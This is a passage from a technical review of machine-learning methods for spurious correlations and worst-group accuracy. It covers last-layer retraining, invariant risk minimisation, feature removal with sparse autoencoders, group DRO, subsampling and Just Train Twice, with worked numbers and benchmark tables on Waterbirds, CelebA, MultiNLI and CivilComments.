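| Groups balanced (their version of DFR) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

On average, class-balanced retraining reached 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy, and unbalanced retraining reached 76%. The group counts explain much of the difference between datasets. The backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set are already balanced, so balancing the classes also balances the groups, which makes the method nearly equivalent to DFR. On CivilComments, class balancing gives even the smallest group about 19% of the weight, close to the 25% it would have if the groups were balanced. On CelebA, it raises the share of blond men only from 0.9% to 3.0%. The classes in MultiNLI are already balanced, so class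 balancing changes nothing.

The first few minority examples matter most. LaBonte and colleagues started from group-balanced held-out sets and replaced some of the worst-group examples with others from the same class. With a quarter of the worst-group examples left (23 blond men among 368 images on CelebA), retraining still achieved 67% of the gain over ERM on average.

Another approach is to guess which examples belong to minority groups from the network's mistakes. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), from Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, splits the training set at random. ERM trains the network on 80% of it, and the remaining 20% serves to retrain the last layer. Each example i in that 20% gets a weight

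μᵢ ∝ β · e^(−γp̂ᵢ)

where p̂ᵢ is the probability that the first network gave to the correct class, and β is one divided by the number of held-out examples in that class. With γ = 0, only the classes are balanced. With γ = 4.4, an example to which the network gave a probability of 5% counts about 52 times as much as one in the same class at 95%. The calculation needs held-out examples, because a fully trained network is confident about nearly all of its training examples, including the minority. A further penalty, proportional to the squared distance between the new weights and the old ones, keeps the last layer from fitting only the hard examples.

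On Waterbirds with γ = 4.4, the two minority groups received 46% of the total weight, although they make up 5% of the training data. Worst-group accuracy was 90.4% on Waterbirds, 82.0% on CelebA, 73.4% on MultiNLI and 68.7% on CivilComments. Qiu and colleagues also tested pneumonia detection on chest X-rays from two sources, a setup similar to the 2018 hospital example. AFR raised worst-group accuracy from 4.4% to 56.0%, slightly better than random guessing, but mean accuracy fell from 95.3% to 70.1%.

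On CelebA, guessing does not balance the groups, because the group with the second-lowest accuracy is 14 times as large as the group of blond men and takes up much of the extra weight. Qiu and colleagues trained a small network to find the best possible weighting from the predictions and class labels alone, and even this did not balance them. Weights calculated from the true groups gave about 86%.

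AFR still uses group labels to choose γ and the penalty strength, but it can work with only a few. On Waterbirds, five labelled validation examples gave nearly the full improvement. DFR overfitted when trained on the same five examples and did worse than ERM.

LaBonte and colleagues also proposed SELF, which selects held-out examples by disagreement instead of mistakes. It compares the fully trained network with a copy saved earlier in training, obtains class labels for the held-out examples on which their predictions differ most, and adjusts the last layer on these. It needed less than 3% of the held-out class labels, plus group labels for tuning, and reached 83.9% on CelebA and 70.7% on MultiNLI. Choosing the examples at random gave 80.2% and 65.0%, with much more variation between runs on CelebA.

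### A failed explanation: neural collapse

LaBonte and colleagues split each dataset at random, trained on 95% of it with balanced classes, and retrained the last layer on the other 5%, also with balanced classes. Worst-group accuracy was up to 17 points higher than with class-balanced ERM on the whole dataset, although both parts had the same shortage of minority examples. Worst-group accuracy fell only on MultiNLI. They called the improvement a "free lunch" and did not explain it.

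In December 2025, Hill and colleagues, including two of the 2023 paper's authors, tested an explanation based on neural collapse. This is a late stage of training in which all training examples of a class end up with nearly the same representation, the class mean. Majority examples dominate these means, so a last layer that separates the means would be biased towards the majority. Held-out examples do not collapse this way. Gradient descent on them should gradually approach the max-margin classifier, which earlier theory had linked to the best worst-group accuracy under certain conditions.

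The first test was whether collapse occurs at all. The team's measure compares the spread of the features within classes with the distance between class means. For two classes it reduces to

2v / D²

where D is the distance between the two means and v is the variance within classes along the line that joins them. Collapse would bring the measure close to zero. Calculating it exactly for a ResNet-50 would have taken 150 GiB of memory for the matrices, so the team estimated it with random vectors, which took 2.3 MiB.

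On all four benchmarks, the measure fell during the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. Its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other. However, the team measured 100,352 features per image, 49 times the 2,048 that reach a ResNet-50's last layer. They apparently used the features at each position in the image, before the network averages them. The averaged features may have collapsed further.

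The margins did not support the hypothesis either. If a larger margin made the classifier more robust, groups with a larger minimum margin on the held-out data should have had higher test accuracy. Over three training runs per dataset, the correlation between the two was about 0.3 on Waterbirds, 0.5 on CelebA, and close to zero on CivilComments. The last layer also converged extremely slowly to the max-margin classifier. The known worst-case rate is proportional to log(log t)/log t after t steps, which falls by only about a third between a thousand steps and a million. In the experiments, the last layer was still some way from the max-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps.

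### Group balance in the held-out data

Hill and colleagues then varied the group ratio, the size of the minority groups divided by that of the majority groups, from 0.05 to 1. They set this ratio separately for the training set and the held-out set, kept the amount of data constant, and gave the ERM baseline the held-out examples as extra training data. Retraining clearly improved on ERM only when the held-out set had a higher group ratio than the training set. When the ratio was lower, retraining reduced performance on the worst group.

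A last layer retrained at a given ratio had about the same worst-group accuracy as a network trained by ERM at that ratio. The correlation between the two accuracies averaged more than 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. It was less consistent on CelebA, where coefficients ranged from 0.35 to 0.93. A Swin Transformer gave similar results to the ResNet-50 on the two image datasets.

The earlier Gaussian model shows why the held-out ratio should matter so much. If the representation consists of one core and one spurious feature of equal strength, a new last layer fit by least squares gives the spurious feature c/(2 − c²) times the core feature's weight, where c = 2q − 1 and q is the share of held-out data in which the attribute agrees with the label.

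| Held-out group ratio | Spurious weight relative to core weight | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.77 | 57% |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 79% |
| 1 | 0 | 84% |

The group ratio of the original training set doesn't appear in this calculation. Once the representation is frozen, the training set can affect the result only through the quality of the features.

Experiments on the benchmarks with their usual group proportions gave consistent results. On all four datasets, retraining without class balancing on held-out data as imbalanced as the training set either did worse than ERM or was within one standard deviation of it. Hill and colleagues therefore attribute most of the "free lunch" to a weak baseline. The 2023 experiments had balanced the classes during ERM by sampling the rare class more often, which can severely reduce worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments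 over a long training run. Retraining the last layer with balanced classes recovers the lost accuracy, generally to about the level of the best class-balanced ERM.

For Waterbirds, they point out that the 2023 team retrained on the validation set, whose backgrounds are balanced. This explains the results in the earlier table, but not the improvement that LaBonte and colleagues also reported when both parts came from the training set.

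Group balance doesn't explain all of the results. On CelebA and CivilComments, a few combinations of balancing methods beat every version of ERM by at least one standard deviation, perhaps because of the particular examples in the held-out set. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, and Hill and colleagues cite evidence that the best mixture there contains more majority examples. They still expect DFR to be roughly the upper limit for retraining methods that don't use group labels, since AFR and class balancing only approximate what DFR does directly.

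### Choosing weights for a small held-out set

Rather than discard majority examples to balance a held-out set, one can keep them all and give the rare ones more weight in the loss. The usual weight is the majority class's frequency divided by the rare class's, which is 4 when the rare class makes up 20% of the data. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) shows that this weight is too small to equalise the error rates when the held-out set is small relative to the number of features.

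They analyse two classes whose representations follow normal distributions with the same spread around opposite means. Let π be the share of the rare class and δ the number of features divided by the number of held-out examples. For the squared loss, and in the limit of many features and examples, the weight that gives both classes the same error rate is

ρ = r + (r − 1) · δ / (2π − δ), where r = (1 − π)/π

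The first term is the usual ratio. The second disappears when examples are plentiful and grows without limit as δ approaches 2π. Beyond that point, no weight can equalise the errors, so the number of features has to be less than twice the number of rare examples.

With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the weight rises from 4 to 7. If the class means are also two standard deviations from the midpoint between them, the paper's formulas give an error rate of 5.5% in both classes. Discarding majority examples until the classes are equal gives a higher error rate, 9.1%, because the last layer then has less data to learn from.

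Equalizing the error rates across classes does not necessarily minimize the worst-class error. The proof of optimality assumes that increasing the rare class's weight always lowers its error, which held in the paper's simulations. The assumption could fail at very large weights, because a few examples can then dominate the fit.

Real representations contain many redundant features, so Stromberg and colleagues counted only the directions needed to capture 99% of the variance. They found three for a hair-texture task on CelebA and two for telling aeroplanes from trucks. With this count and 20 held-out images, the formula gives a weight of 5.3 instead of 3.8 on CelebA, and the larger weight considerably improved performance on the worst class. With 1,000 images the two weights were nearly the same, and neither was the best. The count of directions is a rule of thumb, and the analysis covers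 rare classes rather than groups defined by a spurious attribute.

Some results on group balance also conflict with the preference for weighting over discarding data. On CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues got only 67.7% when they sampled the groups equally often from the full validation set, but 88.3% with DFR, which discards majority examples. Hill and colleagues also found discarding best on CelebA. But LaBonte and colleagues reached 87.0% with equal sampling and an L2 penalty, so the penalty and other training settings may matter as much as the balancing method.

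### In what sense retraining selects core features

Retraining does not have to remove features to be effective. LaBonte and colleagues found that L1 and L2 penalties performed similarly in their version of DFR. They suspect that training the last layer in small gradient steps kept the L1 penalty from setting weights exactly to zero. The robust classifiers on these benchmarks may therefore still use background features, but with reduced weights.

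The procedure also doesn't identify which features are core. It gives weight to whatever features predict the label in the held-out data, where balancing the groups makes the background uninformative. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks to classify the landscape in Waterbirds, with the bird as the spurious feature. At 95% correlation, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on normal images and 93.1% with the birds removed. The representation again contained good features for the task, but these were the background features that DFR is supposed to suppress when classifying birds. Retraining on data balanced across the known groups may not reduce the influence of an unlabelled attribute.

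The representation also affects how much retraining the last layer can change a classifier. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict. A standard ResNet-50 classified by shape in 21.4% of such cases. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%.

Retraining the last layer also did little to reduce reliance on backgrounds in a test with nine broad ImageNet classes. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained it on images of objects pasted onto random backgrounds, which should have made the background useless for predicting the class. On new images of this kind, the share of predictions that matched the background's class instead of the object's fell from 14.8% to 11.2%.

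## Selecting and removing individual features

Last-layer retraining reweights features, and the L1 penalty in DFR drops some of them as a by-product. Other methods explicitly select which features a classifier may use, so they need evidence about which ones are spurious. This evidence can come from attribute labels, differences between several sources of training data, or people who inspect what each feature responds to.

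### Removal with attribute labels

Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (*Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, 2023) fitted linear classifiers to three frozen pretrained image networks' representations of the Waterbirds training images. A classifier trained with ERM on all 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 reached 60.2% worst-group accuracy.

The team first tried deleting individual features. They outlined the bird in each image with a segmentation program and calculated how strongly each pixel influenced each feature. A feature's score was the average influence of the bird pixels minus that of the background pixels. Keeping only the 100 highest-scoring features raised worst-group accuracy to 67.7%.

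Deletion works only if the bird and the background affect different features. Suppose that a representation has two features,

x₁ = c + s and x₂ = c − s

where c is the core signal and s the spurious one. Dropping either feature leaves a mixture, but the sum x₁ + x₂ = 2c contains no spurious signal. A random rotation of the ResNet-50 features, which mixes them without losing information, made the same kind of selection much less effective. The original features were therefore already partly separated. In DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels, deleting features did not help at all, probably because most of them respond to both bird and background.

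Darbinyan and colleagues therefore looked for better combinations of features. They trained a linear encoder to split the representation into a part that predicts the bird, a part that predicts the background, and a remainder. A linear decoder had to reconstruct the original representation from all three. The loss also penalised statistical dependence between the bird part and the background part. Bird and background are correlated in the training set, so they sampled all four groups equally often during this step, which requires a background label for every training image.

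| Features given to the classifier | Worst-group accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All features (ERM) | 60.2% | 83.1% |
| 100 features with the highest scores | 67.7% | 88.0% |
| Bird part of the encoding | 78.7% | 91.2% |
| 20 principal components of the bird part | 81.7% | 93.9% |
| All features, trained on balanced backgrounds | 82.9% | 92.3% |

The team treats the last row as an upper bound. Separating the features closed 81% of the gap between ERM and this bound, and selecting further within the bird part closed 95%. The upper bound is uncertain by about four points.

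The further selection was necessary because the encoder probably shrinks background signals in the bird part without eliminating them. A linear classifier with no penalty on its weights can undo this, for example by giving a signal shrunk to a hundredth of its original size a weight 100 times as large. Keeping only the first 20 principal components, the directions in which the data vary most, discards the shrunken signals. The same step lowered worst-group accuracy to 51.3% when applied directly to the original representation, because the background accounts for much of the variation there.

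The upper bound holds only for this way of fitting the classifier. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 88.7% using DFR on an ImageNet representation that they had not adapted to Waterbirds either. They used far fewer group labels, although they had a balanced validation set. On this benchmark, removing features clearly improves on ERM, but there is no sign that it improves on retraining.

### Invariant risk minimisation

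A developer may not know the spurious attribute but may have data from several hospitals or several years. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed keeping the features whose relation to the label is the same in every such source, which they call an environment. With Rᵉ for the risk in environment e, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) chooses a representation φ and a last layer w that

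minimise the sum of Rᵉ(w ∘ φ) over all training environments,

subject to w being the best possible last layer for φ in each environment separately.

This is expensive to solve, because checking the condition means fitting a last layer to every environment each time the representation changes. The practical version, IRMv1, treats the whole network f as the representation, fixes the last layer at multiplication by w = 1, and minimises

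Σₑ [ Rᵉ(f) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w · f) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

If the slope is not zero, scaling all the scores up or down would lower the risk in that environment, so the classifier is either overconfident or underconfident there.

### Colored MNIST worked through

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on Colored MNIST, the tinted digits described earlier, using the two parts of the training data as environments. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) gives the exact settings. Because a quarter of the labels are wrong, a classifier that recognized every digit correctly would match only 75% of them.

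| Agreement with the label | First training environment | Second training environment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |

With both training environments pooled, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time. When colour and shape conflict, colour gives odds of 5.7 to 1 for one label and shape gives only 3 to 1 for the other, so the best classifier for the pooled data always follows colour. Its accuracy is 85% in training and 10% on the test set.

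Colour violates the IRM condition because a last layer fitted to colour alone would assign odds of 4 to 1 in the first environment and 9 to 1 in the second. Shape satisfies the condition because its odds are 3 to 1 in both, and a classifier that uses only shape is 75% accurate in every environment. In the original experiment, IRM reached about 67% accuracy on the test set and ERM about 17%.

IRMv1 replaces the condition with a penalty, and the outcome then depends on λ. A classifier that predicts from colour with 85% confidence has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.423 and an average squared slope of 0.0075. The corresponding figures for a shape classifier with 75% confidence are 0.562 and 0. The total therefore favours shape over this colour classifier only if

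λ > (0.562 − 0.423) / 0.0075 ≈ 19

Choosing λ by accuracy on data that resemble the training set would give the wrong value, because colour is 85% accurate on such data and shape is 75% accurate.

The correlation between colour and label also has to differ between the training environments. Pooling the two environments and splitting them at random would make colour agree with the label 85% of the time in both halves, so IRM would not reject colour as a feature.

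### Objections to invariant risk minimisation

Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied a model with many spurious features whose averages differ between environments. They proved that a linear version of IRM can fail unless there are more training environments than spurious features. With fewer environments, some combination of the spurious features predicts the label equally well in all of them, so using it satisfies IRM's invariance condition and lowers the risk. Colored MNIST is an easy case because it has two environments and only one spurious feature, but a photograph could have hundreds of spurious features.

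Their result for nonlinear networks is worse for IRM. They constructed a classifier that incurs almost no IRM penalty in training but behaves like an ERM classifier on almost all test data that differ enough from the training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues designed IRM for such test data. The construction shows that such a classifier exists, but not how often training finds one.

The penalty in IRMv1 is also weaker than the original condition. It checks only whether rescaling the scores would help, so it can accept a classifier for which a different last layer would be better in some environment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) examines this weakness, partly on variants of Colored MNIST. The failure was clearest when colour, rather than shape, had the stable relation to the label.

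*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports that IRM did no better than ERM on two other coloured versions of MNIST, although training on greyscale images worked perfectly. Each label had two colours, and in one version their ratio was 60:40 in the first environment and 40:60 in the second. If the two labels shared no colours, as the description suggests, then colour identified the label perfectly in every training environment, and IRM could not have detected that it was spurious.

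In 2023, Darbinyan and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, none of the methods, including IRM, for learning representations without spurious features consistently beat ERM.

### Stable selection in tables of measured variables

Some newer methods apply the idea of stability to choosing columns of a table. Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection*, judge a set of columns by

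U = (mean loss over the environments) + λ · (variance of the loss between environments)

A table with p columns has 2^p subsets of columns, too many to try. The method first gathers candidate subsets from simpler selection techniques. It then trains a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into samples, to produce similar subsets. It draws many subsets while steering the generator towards low values of U, and keeps the columns that appear most often.

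On Colored MNIST, this objective would need nearly the same tuning as IRMv1. Classifiers fitted to colour separately in each environment have losses of 0.50 and 0.33, while those fitted to shape have a loss of 0.56 in both, so U favours shape only if λ exceeds about 19. Equal losses are also an imperfect sign of a core feature, because even a core feature has a higher loss at a hospital with noisier labels.

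Malarkkan and colleagues tested the method on 12 tables of data on subjects such as credit risk, spam and house prices. None of the tests used learned representations. The method had the best average result on all 12 tables. On four of the six classification tasks, it beat the next best method by 0.013 to 0.032 in F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1). On the other two, it led by about 0.14 and 0.15, and the paper does not explain why these leads were so much larger. All the competing methods were other ways of choosing the same number of columns. The main results include no ERM classifier trained on every column, so they do not show whether selection itself made the predictions more robust.

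Swaroop, Krishnamurti and Wilder (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Feature Selection*, address a different problem. A clinic that can afford only a short questionnaire has to choose k questions that will be useful for every group of patients. The objective is

minimise over sets of k features: the largest loss in any group, when each group gets its own model

To search without trying every set of features, the method adds random noise to each feature, adjusts the amounts, and keeps the k features that end up with the least noise. It uses noise because noise destroys information permanently. Multiplying unwanted features by small numbers would not work, because a model can undo the scaling, as the classifier in the Waterbirds experiment probably did.

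Because each group has its own model, this objective does not exclude spurious features. In one of the team's simulations, a variable raises the outcome in one group and lowers it in another, and it is useful in both. The background in Waterbirds is similar if one group contains the birds on their usual background and the other contains the rest. The background then predicts the label perfectly in each group, but in opposite directions, so a single classifier for both groups would need to ignore it.

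Swaroop and colleagues tested their selection method on simulated data, census records and income records, again without learned representations. As in the diffusion study, they compared it mainly with other selection methods, and on the census task its squared error was about a tenth of theirs.

### Switching off gender in a classifier of professions

A language model's features are hard to inspect because a single one often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to reconstruct the model's internal activity from a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these new features respond to one recognisable concept, such as female pronouns.

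Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such features to repair a classifier that tells professors from nurses by their biographies. In its training data all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels could not reveal which property mattered. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Find the autoencoder features that contribute most to the classifier's predictions. For a classifier built on the small language model Pythia-70M, there were 67.
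2. Have a person look at the text that activates each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task. The team rejected 55 of the 67, including features that promote female-associated language.
3. Set the rejected features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those features still switched off.

The team used biographies of female professors and male nurses only for testing. Step 3 raised worst-group accuracy from 24.4% to 76.0%, and step 4 raised it to 89.0%. Retraining on biased data can help here because the features that made gender easy to use are gone. Switching off 55 of the model's original neurons gave only 41.5%, even though the team chose them using balanced data with gender labels.

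In June 2026, Yin, Wei and colleagues repeated the comparison on two larger models in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. Their own method, CircuitLasso, uses regression with an L1 penalty to find the important features, and a person again decides which of them concern gender. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
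|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on biased data | 24.4% | 4.1% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 76.0% | 43.7% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 89.0% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso | 75.8% | 50.5% | 69.8% |
| CircuitLasso, then retraining | 88.7% | 92.9% | 91.5% |
| Linear probe on a few autoencoder features | 70.0% | 87.5% | 91.0% |
| ERM on balanced data | 91.4% | 91.7% | 90.5% |

After retraining, both methods came close to the classifier trained on balanced data or slightly exceeded it. CircuitLasso's main advantage is speed. On Gemma-2-2B it took 47 seconds, compared with 371 for SHIFT, not counting human inspection. On the larger models, the linear probe did nearly as well as either method with retraining. The evidence is also limited to one pair of professions and one spurious attribute that was known in advance.

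A statistical test can't replace the human judgement in step 2. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) compared autoencoder features with artificial copies that have similar correlations with each other but no link of their own to the label. Of 512 features, 332 were more useful than their copies for predicting the sentiment of film reviews, and 129 of these beat their copies by enough to be selected. Enkhbayar did not test the selection under a shift. In the biased biographies, gender features would easily pass the comparison with their copies, because gender predicts the profession perfectly.

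### The spurious-correlation-removal test

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test for sparse autoencoders. They train one classifier on biased data and another to predict the spurious attribute, such as gender. They then switch off the n autoencoder features that matter most to the second classifier and measure the first one's accuracy on balanced data. The score is

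(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a classifier trained on the intended label − accuracy before)

A score of 0 means no improvement and 1 means complete repair. The test covers four pairs of professions, with gender as the spurious attribute, and four pairs of product categories, with review sentiment as the spurious attribute.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the benchmark five times on a published Gemma-2-2B autoencoder with about 65,000 features. The mean score was 0.174 with ten features removed and 0.351 with 500, so even removing 500 recovered only about a third of the lost accuracy. Applying the benchmark's formula to the results for professors and nurses gives SHIFT, without retraining, a score of 0.86 on Pythia-70M but only 0.13 on Gemma-2-2B.

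Chanin also found that the test is a poor guide to the quality of an autoencoder. On artificial data with known features, a perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones when ten features were removed. When 500 were removed, better autoencoders tended to score lower (rank correlation −0.64). On Gemma-2-2B, scores with 500 features removed fell as training went on. Chanin advises against using the test to evaluate autoencoders. The score still measures how much accuracy a particular removal recovers.

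This makes other recent results harder to interpret. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports that a new way of training autoencoders improved the score at every level of sparsity on Pythia-160M, but on Gemma-2-2B only when more than about 110 features were active at a time. It is hard to tell from this test alone whether these autoencoders separate concepts better.

### Overlapping features

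Removing a spurious feature reduces accuracy if the feature overlaps with the core feature. In the earlier Gaussian model, the two were separate numbers. Suppose instead that each is a direction in a larger representation, with ρ the cosine of the angle between them. A linear rule that ignores the spurious signal must use weights perpendicular to its direction, which leaves only a fraction √(1 − ρ²) of the core signal. For ρ = 0.6 the fraction is 0.8, and accuracy falls from Φ(1) = 84.1% to Φ(0.8) = 78.8% in every group.

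Removing features can also reduce a classifier's accuracy without destroying the information it needs. After SHIFT, the Gemma-2-2B classifier's gender score was 51.6%, close to the 50% expected by chance, but its accuracy was only 72.8% on average and 43.7% in the worst group. These figures suggest that it recognised nearly everyone in one profession and fewer than half the people in the other, whatever their gender. The removed features had probably helped balance its predictions between the two professions. Retraining raised average accuracy to 94.2%, so the remaining features still carried plenty of information about profession.

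The opposite problem is incomplete removal. Karvonen and colleagues found that most types of autoencoder did worse on the removal test as they grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. They suspect that a larger autoencoder splits a broad concept into many narrow ones, so switching off a few leaves the rest in place. One type, which learns broad and narrow features together, generally improved with size on Gemma-2-2B. Chanin's findings make such comparisons less certain.

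Information about an attribute can also remain in features that seem unrelated to it. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms" from their dataset of biographies before training a classifier. The classifier still used other words that acted as proxies for gender.

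## Reweighting training examples by group

Last-layer retraining and most feature selection methods leave the representation as ERM produced it. The main alternative is to train the whole network but change how much each training example counts. The simplest version weights each example by one divided by the size of its group. On Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land then counts as much as 62 landbirds on land, and each of the four groups contributes a quarter of the loss.

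### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Equal weights don't ensure equal accuracy, because some groups are harder to fit than others. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) therefore adjusts the weights during training. It looks for the network that minimises

max over groups g of [ average loss over the training examples in g ]

This also minimises the loss on the worst mixture of the groups. The algorithm that Sagawa and colleagues developed for this purpose gives every group a weight q_g, with the weights adding up to 1, and repeats four steps:

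1. Pick a group g at random and draw a training example from it.
2. Multiply q_g by e^(ηℓ), where ℓ is the network's loss on the example and η is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take a gradient step on the example's loss, multiplied by q_g.

Suppose four groups start with a weight of 0.25 each, η is 0.1, and the loss stays at 2.0 in one group and 0.1 in the others. After ten updates per group, the high-loss group's weight rises to 0.69. If its loss later falls below that of the other groups, its weight shrinks again. Training takes less than 5% longer than with ERM. For convex losses, the gap to the best possible worst-group loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T steps, but this guarantee doesn't cover deep networks.

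For convex losses, some set of fixed group weights also gives the group DRO solution, but finding those weights requires solving the group DRO problem first. For neural networks, such weights may not exist. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, sampling all groups equally often gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, while group DRO gave 91.4% and 88.9%. The difference was largest on MultiNLI, where group DRO reached 77.7% and equal sampling reached 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4%. Equal sampling seems to have overemphasised the rare group there at the expense of the others.

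### Why group DRO needs regularisation

A large network can fit every group perfectly, which brings the largest group loss close to zero and leaves group DRO almost nothing to improve. With standard settings, both ERM and group DRO classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly even in the worst group, partly by memorising them. Sagawa and colleagues tried to prevent this with an L2 penalty on the weights, 10,000 times the usual strength on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. They also tried early stopping, which ends training after a few epochs (passes through the training data). The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

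| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularisation made ERM worse on its worst group, because a network that can't fit everything has to make errors somewhere, and the average loss rises least if they fall on a small group. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM classified only 35.7% of its worst group correctly even in training, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. The penalty also kept test accuracy closer to training accuracy, so group DRO's improvement in training carried over to new images. Under standard settings, group DRO was already 17 points ahead on Waterbirds, although the paper describes the two methods as performing similarly there.

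Even with the strong penalty, group DRO still overfits small groups more than large ones. Its accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest Waterbirds group, waterbirds on land, and 1.0 point lower for the largest, landbirds on land. The team therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss before comparing the groups, where n_g is the group's size. With C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the smallest group and 0.03 for the largest, so training concentrates on the smallest group even when the measured losses are equal. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

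### Subsampling all groups to equal size

A cruder method is to discard examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest, then run ERM on the rest. On Waterbirds, this leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared this method with group DRO and equal sampling, trying 50 combinations of settings for each. They chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

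| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Groups sampled equally often | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Groups cut to equal size | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Group DRO had the best average, but only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling averaged 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%, a difference well within the variation between runs. The team conjectures that negations occur in too few MultiNLI sentences to dominate training. Removing such a weak correlation gains little, and subsampling discards 96% of the data to do it.

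Subsampling depends much less on regularisation than reweighting does. Reweighting leaves the max-margin classifier unchanged, but subsampling can change it by removing examples that determine the margin. In deep networks trained without early stopping and with only a weak penalty, average worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points for subsampling, 12 points for equal sampling and 10.3 points for group DRO. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) includes a proof that equalising group sizes lowers the worst-group error of max-margin classifiers when the features have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. A large group then contains more extreme examples than a small one, which skews the boundary between the classes.

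Idrissi and colleagues also suggest that equal sampling with early stopping is effectively subsampling, because the network sees only some of the majority examples before training ends. Their best CelebA network stopped after three epochs, when they calculate it had seen 44% of the majority examples. However, if an epoch draws as many images as the training set contains, their formula gives about 44% after one epoch and more than 80% after three, so the resemblance to subsampling is weaker than they suggest.

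Group labels mattered more for choosing settings than for training. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy, averaged over the four datasets, fell from 80.5% to 65.6% when the team chose settings by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group validation accuracy. ERM, which used no group labels in training, reached 73.5% with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy.

### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a method (JTT) for training sets without group labels:

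1. Train a network by ERM for a small number of epochs.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a new network on the whole training set, with each of these examples repeated λ times.

The method relies on the network learning the spurious feature first, in which case its early mistakes should be mostly minority examples. The first training run has to stop at the right time, because a network that has fitted every training example makes no mistakes on them. On Waterbirds, stopping after 40 to 60 epochs worked best.

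| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On Waterbirds, the first network's mistakes matched the minority groups less closely than this description suggests. The published rates imply that it misclassified about 257 training images. Roughly 49 were waterbirds on land and 69 were landbirds on water, but 136 were waterbirds on water, a majority group. Waterbirds are the rarer class, and the network often got them wrong even on their usual background. Repeating these images still helped, since worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7% when Liu and colleagues left them out of the repeated examples. JTT therefore works partly by balancing the classes. Replacing every repeated example with a random one from the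 same group made almost no difference (86.0%), so the mix of groups matters more than the particular images.

Keeping the list of mistakes fixed also helps. A variant that updated the list during the second training reached 88.6% worst-group accuracy with updates every 50 epochs, but 77.1% with updates every 10. A related method that always trains on the examples with the highest current loss reached only 75.9%. Waterbirds on land varied between 1% and 10% of those examples during training, compared with a constant 19% of JTT's list.

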